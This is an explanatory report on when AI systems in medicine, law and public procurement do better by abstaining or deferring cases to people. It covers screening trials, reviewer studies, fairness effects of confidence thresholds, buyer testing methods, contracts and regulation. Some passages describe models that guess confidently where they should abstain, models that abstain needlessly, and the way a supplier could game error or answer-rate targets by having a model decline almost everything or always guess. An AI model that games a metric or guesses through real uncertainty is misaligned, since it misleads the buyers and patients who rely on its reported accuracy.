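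For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score level. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't distort them, then passes a new case to a clinician if its score falls in a range where clinicians do better.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK two people normally read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. CoDoC used the AI's result for most scans and sent the rest through this process.

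| | Normal process | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 41 |
| Human readings per woman | 2.1 | 0.7 |

(The abstract gives the cut in false alarms as 25%, although the rates in the table imply about 20%.)

CoDoC was less useful for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues combined it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them, but a human had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. It didn't improve on the two most accurate systems working alone, and a much more flexible rule didn't either, even when the researchers let it learn from the test cases. Those two systems were far better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores didn't show where a radiologist would have done better.

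Deferring cases to people can therefore stop raising accuracy as models improve. Before hiring reviewers, a buyer can test whether deferral would help by comparing its own staff's accuracy with the model's at each level of the model's confidence.

All these results come from old records. The clinicians read the scans before an AI system handed them any cases, and they might read a scan differently if they knew that an AI system had passed it on.

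### MASAI: how many people should read a scan?

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every scan. An AI system rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists saw the rating, and on the riskier scans the system also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

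In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported safety results for the first 80,033 women in a screening trial. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard double reading group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. For the full trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

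The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some of them might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women.

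| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

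MASAI is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can decide where human attention should go. However, radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's marks, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the trial covered only one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might do worse. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read scans alone.

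In the UK, researchers have tested an AI system as a replacement for the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past scans from about 45,600 women and asked 22 readers to settle the disputed cases afresh. The number of ordinary readings halved, but the number of cases that needed a panel of two readers rose by 53%. At the center that convened a panel only when readers disagreed, it rose by 142%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming that a panel takes five times as long as one reading. (On that assumption, their counts give about 34%.)

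The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers came to light only later, between screenings or at the next one. Deferring to the AI more often wouldn't have been a simple remedy, because the panels also cut false alarms from 11.8% of healthy women to 3.2%. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that scans in a trial run at 12 UK sites differed enough from earlier ones that the AI's threshold needed resetting. A deployer who plans staffing from a pilot at one site could therefore find that the model hands far more cases to people at the next.

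### What reviewers do with a deferred case

The cases that a model hands to people are often hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) examines the task of judging whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI handed people only the 1% of photographs it was least able to judge, which would cut human work from 302 hours a month to about three.

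Volunteers had judged about 96% of photographs correctly overall, but 198 paid participants were right only about 60% of the time on 80 photographs on which the AI had abstained. The participants were less practiced than the volunteers, and the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Even so, the gap is a reason not to judge reviewers by their overall accuracy. If h were 62% instead of 96%, the highest possible k would fall from about 26 to 2.6.

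Participants saw one of four messages with each photograph.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI passed this on | 61.9% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The AI's guess, with or without a note that it had passed the case on | 57.8% on average |

People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had abstained on a photograph, perhaps because they looked harder. Seeing the AI's guess made them less accurate overall. Their accuracy rose by about 5 points when the guess was right but fell by about 9 when it was wrong. Correct guesses had less room to help because people could usually recognize those photographs on their own.

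An organization that uses a language model could likewise tell reviewers that the model abstained and hide its draft answer until they have recorded their own. It should test this first, since a draft may contain useful leads, such as the name of a relevant statute. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks. The two wildlife experts they tested also did better when they knew that the AI had passed a photograph to them, but its guesses affected them slightly differently.

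### Answers that arrive without a warning

People also have to deal with the answers a model does give, some of which are wrong. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who saw a wrong guess with no sign that the AI was unsure were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A more reliable model can make people less careful. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI put in less effort and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or no AI.

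A model that abstains well could lose some of its advantage if staff trust it more and check its answers less carefully. In the September results, Argon gave 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-6 Astra gave 18.9. If staff expected errors from GPT-6 Astra and caught 60% of them, but trusted Argon and caught none, they would miss about 7.5 errors per 100 questions with either model. GPT-6 Astra's answers would still take more time to check. A deployer can measure this effect by adding a few answers it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

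Asking a person to approve every answer isn't a reliable solution. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do harm when the AI was better. In one example from the study, an AI system detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy by itself, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*).

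These averages don't rule out deferral. A person who can overrule every answer can change correct ones to wrong ones, whereas under deferral the person sees only the cases that the model passes on. But the AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, so giving a person the final say probably lowers accuracy on more tasks now.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, however, reports that in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, pooling diagnoses from people and AI models gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. Pooling works best if the opinions are independent, which is another reason for reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the model's.

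### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

An abstention threshold that raises a model's average accuracy can lower its accuracy for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell steadily on one dataset and rose and fell on three. On the fifth, it rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

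The cause is confident errors. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to drain it, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these errors because it removes only the answers with low confidence.

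In the imaginary example below, the model first answers all cases from two groups of 100 patients and then withholds its least confident answers.

| | Typical patients | Patients the model often misreads |
|---|---|---|
| All cases answered | 90 right, 10 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| With a threshold | 78 right, 2 wrong | 30 right, 30 wrong |
| Cases withheld | 20 | 40 |
| Selective accuracy | rises from 90% to 97.5% | falls from 60% to 50% |

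Selective accuracy for both groups together rises from 75% to 77%, so a deployer who looked only at the total would think the threshold had worked. At k = 5, the threshold cuts the loss for typical patients by 40% (from 50 units to 30) but the loss for other patients by only 5% (from 200 to 190). The other patients also have twice as many cases in the queue.

A deployer can measure coverage and selective accuracy for each group. Jones and colleagues also suggest a comparison to show how much of the gap comes from the threshold. It keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the threshold does, but spreads them over the groups at random. In the example, the threshold keeps 72% of all right answers and 64% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares to the second group gives an accuracy of about 63%. The group's actual accuracy is 50%, so the way the threshold distributes abstentions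 lowers it by about 13 points.

These measures cover only the model, and the reviewers can change the outcome. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flags offensive tweets. Its false-alarm rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while a simulated reviewer had a gap of 3 points. Combining the system and the reviewer by confidence widened the gap to 44.9 points. With a different reviewer, who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English, the gap was 15.1 points. A fair reviewer will not necessarily correct an unfair model, so a deployer has to compare the final decisions and waiting times for each group.

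Deferral can also help a group on which a model performs badly. CoDoC sent radiologists more scans from women over 70, for whom the AI gave more false alarms than the radiologists did, even though CoDoC had no information about age. Jones and colleagues found that an abstention threshold can help every group if the model is trained to be about equally accurate across groups when it answers every case. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

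Organizations often lack the data to check for differences between groups. MASAI didn't record race or ethnicity. Warren and colleagues examined 29 subgroups of women and found no notable differences, but 25 had fewer than 300 cancers, too few for precise estimates. For small groups, a deployer may need to collect extra cases and verify their answers, including a sample of cases in which the model was confident, because those contain the harmful errors.

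## How should a buyer test models before a high-stakes use?

Buyers can use public scores to rule out models with little effort, but those scores come from other people's questions and settings. To learn how often a model will be wrong or abstain on their own cases, buyers have to run it on a sample of those cases.

### Why a public lead may not carry over

AA-Omniscience tests whether models can answer hard questions from memory. A clinic's model will probably have access to the patient's record and a drug reference, so it needs less recall, but it has to notice when the record doesn't contain the answer. Models that do equally well on one kind of task can differ on another. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus 5.5 got 58% of the knowledge questions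 right and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. That eight-point lead might mostly disappear if the models can look facts up.

Some benchmarks are closer to real work. For Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis gives AI agents 120 private legal tasks and checks their work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A law firm could use such results to shortlist models. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard also breaks results down by field, but it uses the net score, which fixes k at 2.

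Settings matter as well. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the firm's overall index at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, one point less than the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at its own maximum. Low effort costs about a tenth as much per task ($0.98 against $10.04), so a buyer could easily choose Opus 5.5 for its published score and then run it at a setting where it scores far lower. Instructions can matter even more. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, for example, it almost stopped abstaining.

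A buyer's choice can change even between versions of the same benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on one version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the next, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why Argon's rate fell so far. The firm had corrected faulty questions, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, since it should have helped GPT-6 Astra too. A buyer with a k of 15 would have rejected Argon based on the older version, where it was worth using only up to a k of about 7.7, and accepted it based on the newer one, where the limit was about 24.

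Buyers can check how much their settings affect a model's score by running the public questions the firm released with the newer version. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991. If a model run with the buyer's instructions and effort setting scores far below its published result, those settings are probably the cause.

The share of unanswerable questions can alone change which model a buyer should choose. AA-Omniscience has no unanswerable questions. In the invented example below, k is 4, and abstaining on an unanswerable question carries no penalty because it is the right response.

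| | Accurate model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with an answer | 80 right, 10 wrong, 10 abstained | 50 right, 5 wrong, 45 abstained |
| Loss on these | 50 | 65 |
| 100 questions with no answer | 50 wrong, 50 abstained | 10 wrong, 90 abstained |
| Loss on these | 200 | 40 |
| Loss per 100 if 5% have no answer | 57.5 | 63.8 |
| Loss per 100 if 20% have no answer | 80 | 60 |

The last two rows differ only in the mix of questions. The cautious model becomes the better choice once about 9% of the questions have no answer.

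A buyer can estimate this share before running any model by having staff read a few hundred past cases and count those that the available information couldn't settle. If they find 27 in 300, the estimate is 9%, but the true share could be from about 6% to 12%. If the changeover point falls within that range, the buyer should have them read more cases.

### Running the test

1. Fix k, or a range for it, and the rule for choosing before any model runs. Otherwise someone who favors one model can adjust k after seeing the results.
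2. Draw cases at random from recent records. Cases that staff remember tend to be unusual ones. Two experts should agree on the right answer to each case before they see what any model wrote, and the buyer should keep the cases private so that they don't end up in training data.
3. Include cases with no right answer. If 5% of the buyer's cases are like this, a sample of 300 will contain only about 15, too few to show how a model handles them. The buyer can add 85 more, for instance by deleting a necessary detail from ordinary cases, and then count each of the 100 as 0.15 of a case.
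4. Run each model exactly as staff will use it, with the same instructions, documents, search tools and effort setting. If software will withhold answers below a confidence threshold, set the threshold on separate cases, because one tuned on the test cases will look better than it is.
5. Record every response as right, wrong or an abstention, along with the model's confidence, the time taken and the cost. The markers shouldn't know which model wrote what, and they need a rule for partial answers before they start. Afterwards, make each model answer the cases it declined, to find out how many abstentions were needless.
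6. Give each wrong answer a loss of k and each abstention on an answerable case a loss of 1, then compare the models case by case.

To compare the models case by case, the buyer subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each case and averages the differences. The table shows invented results for 400 answerable cases at k = 5.

| Accurate model | Cautious model | Cases | Extra loss from the accurate model, per case |
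|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Same outcome | 290 | 0 |
| Right | Abstained | 55 | −1 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | −5 |
| Wrong | Abstained | 40 | +4 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | +5 |
| Abstained | Right | 5 | +1 |

The accurate model loses 110 more units in total, or 27.5 per 100 cases. To see how much of this could be luck, the buyer calculates a 95% interval:

average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of cases)

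Here the interval runs from about 13 to 42 units per 100 cases, well above zero, so the cautious model is very probably better at this k. Treating the two sets of results as coming from unrelated cases would have widened the interval to 7 to 48, and the buyer would have needed nearly twice as many cases to narrow it to the same width. Pairing helps because some cases are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

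Pairing can also reduce the experts' work. When both models give the same answer, they score the same whether it is right or wrong, so the experts only need to mark the cases where the models differ to compare them. The buyer still needs the experts to mark a random sample of the cases where the models agree, to find out whether either model is good enough to use.

The buyer can use the same counts to calculate results for other values of k. The accurate model made 60 errors and 60 abstentions, while the cautious one made 20 errors and 150 abstentions. The cautious model therefore made 40 fewer errors but abstained 90 more times, so the two break even when k is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25. If the buyer's range for k includes 2.25, estimating k more precisely may help more than adding test cases.

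If the buyer tests many models on the same cases, some of the winner's lead will be due to luck. Retesting the winner on a smaller set of fresh cases gives a fairer estimate of how it will perform.

### How many cases are enough?

The number depends mostly on how close the models' error rates are. For two error rates p and q, a standard formula is:

cases per model = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

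If the true rates are p and q, this many cases gives the buyer an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Error rates | Models with about these rates on AA-Omniscience | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 8% | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (older version) | 150 |
| 22% and 17% | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 980 |
| 5% and 2% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 590 |
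| 2% and 1% | – | 2,300 |

The formula assumes separate cases for each model. Running both models on the same cases usually reduces the number needed. For example, if the better model never errs on a case the other gets right, about 780 cases are enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate.

The last row is still a problem for high-stakes buyers, because their everyday cases may be easy enough for both models to have error rates this low. If two experts each spend five minutes on a case, preparing 2,300 cases takes about 380 hours. The savings can still justify that work. If an organization handles 10,000 cases a year and loses $1,000 per wrong answer, choosing a model with a 1% error rate over one with a 2% error rate saves $100,000 a year. A small clinic with a few hundred cases a year can't run such a test alone, but it could pool its cases with other clinics'.

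A model that answers 300 out of 300 test questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1%, by the calculation given earlier for thresholds. After only 30 correct answers out of 30, the true rate could be nearly 10%. At k = 100, an error rate of 1% among the answers given only just meets Chow's rule. Abstentions don't count toward the 300, so a model that answers half of its cases needs about 600 test cases.

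Running 300 cases five times each shows how stable a model's answers are, but it still gives the buyer evidence about only 300 cases. The buyer should average the five results for each case before calculating the confidence interval.

### Do models give the same answer tomorrow?

A test on a single day can miss errors that come and go. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

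Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases models were clearly inconsistent, including one that abandoned a coherent answer. The 22 questions are a weak basis for ranking models, but repeating them daily is worth copying. When a rule changes, a model's correct answer can become wrong, and a buyer will notice only if they also update the reference answers.

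In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested consistency on a larger scale by giving 544 easy prompts to 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants, and the strictest score gives credit for a family only if the model succeeds consistently across the variants and repeated attempts.

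The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. A buyer whose cases include scans or photographed forms should therefore test those separately.

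These scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. The ranking is also a poor guide to abstention. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model tested on easy questions, scoring just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). But its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 59%, which means it guesses on most of the hard questions it can't answer correctly.

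Repeated runs also show whether asking twice, a safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested, would help. Asking twice will often catch an error that appears in one run out of five, but probably not one that appears in all five.

### When the model changes

A model may be superseded before a buyer finishes testing it. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, a week after GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as an upgrade. A buyer who started a three-week test of GPT-6 Sol on its release day would have spent the last two weeks testing the older version.

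Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the new model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was eight points higher than its predecessor's and that its hallucination rate was 54%, down from 60%. Together with the new model's net score of 42, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 27 per 100 questions to about 20, while abstentions hardly changed. The new model is therefore better on such questions at every k of 1 or more, but it scored slightly lower for presentation on a test of office work.

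Another upgrade could be worse for a cautious buyer. If Google replaced Argon with Carbon, most customers would be pleased to get more right answers, but they would also get about twice as many wrong ones. A hospital with a k above about 5 would be worse off, and might not notice unless it counted errors.

The buyer can check each new version by rerunning the original test cases and looking first at those whose outcome has changed, since they show whether the new version makes errors where the old one abstained. The buyer also needs to set any confidence threshold again. Because the questions, documents and rules change too, it is worth adding new cases every few months and rerunning the set even if the supplier hasn't announced an update.

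### What to put in the contract

A test is useful only if the buyer's staff use the same model that was tested. The contract should therefore name the exact version and fix anything else the supplier controls that affects the answers, such as built-in instructions, filters and search tools. Suppliers can't keep every version running forever, so the buyer needs notice before one is withdrawn. The notice should be longer than a retest takes, and the old version should stay available until the buyer has accepted the new one. If each response carries a version number, the buyer can trace an error to the version that made it.

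The buyer should also have the right to rerun its test after any change to the model and to end the contract without penalty if the new version does worse at the agreed k. Otherwise, the buyer may have to keep paying for a model it knows has become less suitable.

A buyer with access to confidence scores can adjust the operating point as k or staffing changes. The contract should state what the score means, since the "confidence" that Jev returns, for example, isn't a probability. It should also bar the supplier from removing the score in an update, because the buyer can't apply a threshold without it.

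Suppliers should report the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each type of case. A single accuracy figure or hallucination rate doesn't show both errors and abstentions. Targets also have to cover both, because a supplier could meet a limit on errors alone by making the model decline almost everything, or a minimum answer rate alone by making it guess. A workable target might be that the model answers at least 60% of cases and gets no more than 2% of those answers wrong.

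The buyer also needs to mark enough answers to enforce such a limit. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, a sample of 500 answers should contain about ten errors, and 16 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The contract could therefore treat 16 or more errors in 500 as a breach. In a sample of 50, two errors would be a 4% error rate, but that could easily happen by chance.

### What the US government asks for

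Large public buyers could make such terms standard. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, and its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers AI purchases in general. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes directives on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on one vendor. Both matter to a buyer who may need to change models.

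A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, deals specifically with language models. It carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order is mainly about political bias, but it also requires that models "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". New federal contracts for language models must include terms on compliance with the order's principles. Where practicable, agencies should add such terms to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt.

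Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force from March 2026, the deadline for agencies to update their policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 doesn't ask for abstention figures, or for error rates. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
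- a summary document, or "card", about the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

The cards often include benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't specify which ones. A vendor could probably meet the minimum without revealing how often its model abstains when it should.

Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including the built-in instructions that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. This is the closest the memo comes to addressing abstention. Scores on the ambiguous questions would distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains, unless the benchmark counts both wrong guesses and abstentions as not correct.

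Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular weakness here because a vendor can choose the questions, instructions and effort setting that suit its model. Buying through a reseller adds another difficulty because, as OMB acknowledges, the reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share. The memo says agencies should consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but it doesn't tell them to retest the model.

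Still, an agency can ask for the figures. The memo lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare offers, as long as the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. An agency could request counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, then rank the offers by their loss at its own k. The straightforward questions are essential because a model that expressed doubt about everything would satisfy the order's wording on uncertainty but be useless to the agency.

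## What do regulators require, and what should they require?

Medical regulators faced this problem long before language models existed, because medical tests also give some patients no clear result. A test for an infection may come back positive, negative or inconclusive, and the company selling it has to decide how to count the inconclusive results.

### Why dropping unclear results flatters a test

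Companies that want to sell a diagnostic test in the United States submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests that are meant to give a positive or negative answer. It calls a result equivocal if the test's instructions class it as indeterminate or in a gray zone, and it warns companies not to discard such results.

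The two usual measures of a test are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

| Result | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 5 |
| Equivocal | 15 | 10 |
| Negative | 5 | 85 |

The test's scores depend on what the company does with the 25 equivocal results.

| Equivocal results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
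|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 94% | 94% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 85% |
| Counted as negative | 80% | 95% |

Dropping the 25 people with equivocal results gives 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity, but no clinic could achieve that with this test, because it has to do something about those people. Treating them as positive lowers specificity by about 9 points, and treating them as negative lowers sensitivity by about 14 points. Equivocal cases tend to be the difficult ones, so leaving them out makes any test look better than it is.

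The FDA suggests reporting both of the lower rows, although it says this won't suit every study. It also recommends reporting the number of unclear results separately for people with and without the condition, along with how many people the study tested and how many it left out of the analysis. Published scores for language models rarely include a count of needless abstentions, which would be the equivalent of splitting unclear results by condition.

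The FDA's guidance also warns against rechecking only the disputed results. In its example, a new test agreed with an older one on 211 of 220 patients. After a third test settled the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rose to 219. It could only rise, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first two tests agreed. The FDA points out that settling the disputes with a coin flip would also have raised it. If an AI supplier asks experts to recheck only the answers marked wrong, its model's measured accuracy can likewise rise but not fall.

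### IDx-DR: an eye test that sometimes gives no result

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. IDx-DR first checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator tries again, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes further attempts. If those fail too, the system abstains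 by reporting "insufficient quality".

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no usable diagnosis from the expert graders to compare with the AI's. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the other 852, or 96.1%. It detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx, the maker, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

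The AI abstained on 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case for the 40 people without an expert diagnosis, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. The table instead applies the FDA's 2007 suggestion to the 33 abstentions.

| The 33 people without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as positive | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
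| Counted as negative | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |

(The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, it corrects for the deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients.)

Counted as negative, the abstentions push sensitivity below its target. Counted as positive, they leave both measures above target. The right count depends on what the clinic does next, and the FDA specified that. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a patient without a result should always be retested immediately or referred to an eye specialist. If clinics follow this instruction, counting abstentions as positive is the fair description. A clinic that sent those people home instead would have missed 35 cases in the trial rather than 25. (The summary gives the number without a result as 38 in places, but only 33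 fits the 96.1%.)

The authorization was less strict about how often IDx-DR could abstain. The maker's plan for validating the photography required usable photographs from only 80% of patients, so the system could have turned away about five times as many people as it did and still met that requirement. Because the main analysis left out people without a result, rejecting more of the doubtful photographs might have raised the system's measured sensitivity.

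Of the 73 people missing from the main analysis for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that couldn't be graded, compared with 10% of the rest. People with cataracts are therefore probably among the most likely to leave without an answer.

The FDA made the conditions for IDx-DR into a rule for all software of this type. Makers must test performance "across the range of available device outcomes", give confidence intervals, and describe in the labeling how well the device performs for each output. They also need a protocol for deciding which technical changes could affect safety. But the rule doesn't set a minimum share of patients who must get a result.

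Later submissions treated that share in different ways. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists "diagnosability" as a main measure of the updated system, alongside sensitivity and specificity. For AEYE-DS, a competing system, Innolitics lists pass marks for sensitivity and specificity but puts the share of patients with usable images, 99.1%, among the additional measures. The lower end of the AEYE-DS confidence interval had to meet the pass marks, which is stricter than requiring only the estimate to meet them. IDx-DR's estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extended down to 81.8%.

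### ChestLink: an AI that reports only normal scans

ChestLink, a system for chest X-rays, abstains far more often. It writes a report by itself only when it is highly confident that a scan shows nothing abnormal, and a radiologist reads the rest. The system received European certification in 2022, and *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, from its developer Oxipit, describes it as the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* cites disagreement among radiologists as a reason the system reports only on healthy patients.

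Oxipit (2022) announced the results of a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. The announcement's wording is confusing, but the figures make sense if they describe the detection of abnormal scans. If 700 of every 1,000 scans are normal, ChestLink would clear about 255 of those and wrongly clear fewer than one of the 300 abnormal ones. Its coverage would be about 26%, and 99.8% of its reports would be right. That coverage fits the company's claim, reported in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022), that the system can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

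By Chow's rule, a system with those results would be worth using up to a k of about 400. Such low coverage is acceptable here because a radiologist would have read every scan anyway, so an abstention is little worse than having no AI. It would be much less acceptable in a clinic with no radiologist to read the remaining three quarters of scans.

### What the EU AI Act says about accuracy

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A general-purpose language model isn't high-risk in itself, but a system built on one can be. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to the choice between accuracy and abstention.

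The EU AI Act's main duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their makers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't set a minimum score or name a metric. *Recital 74*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, adds that the level should reflect the system's purpose and the state of the art.

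The European Commission's *Article 13* requires an AI system's instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect, the circumstances that could change it, and the system's limitations. When appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for specific groups of people and the information users need to interpret its output.

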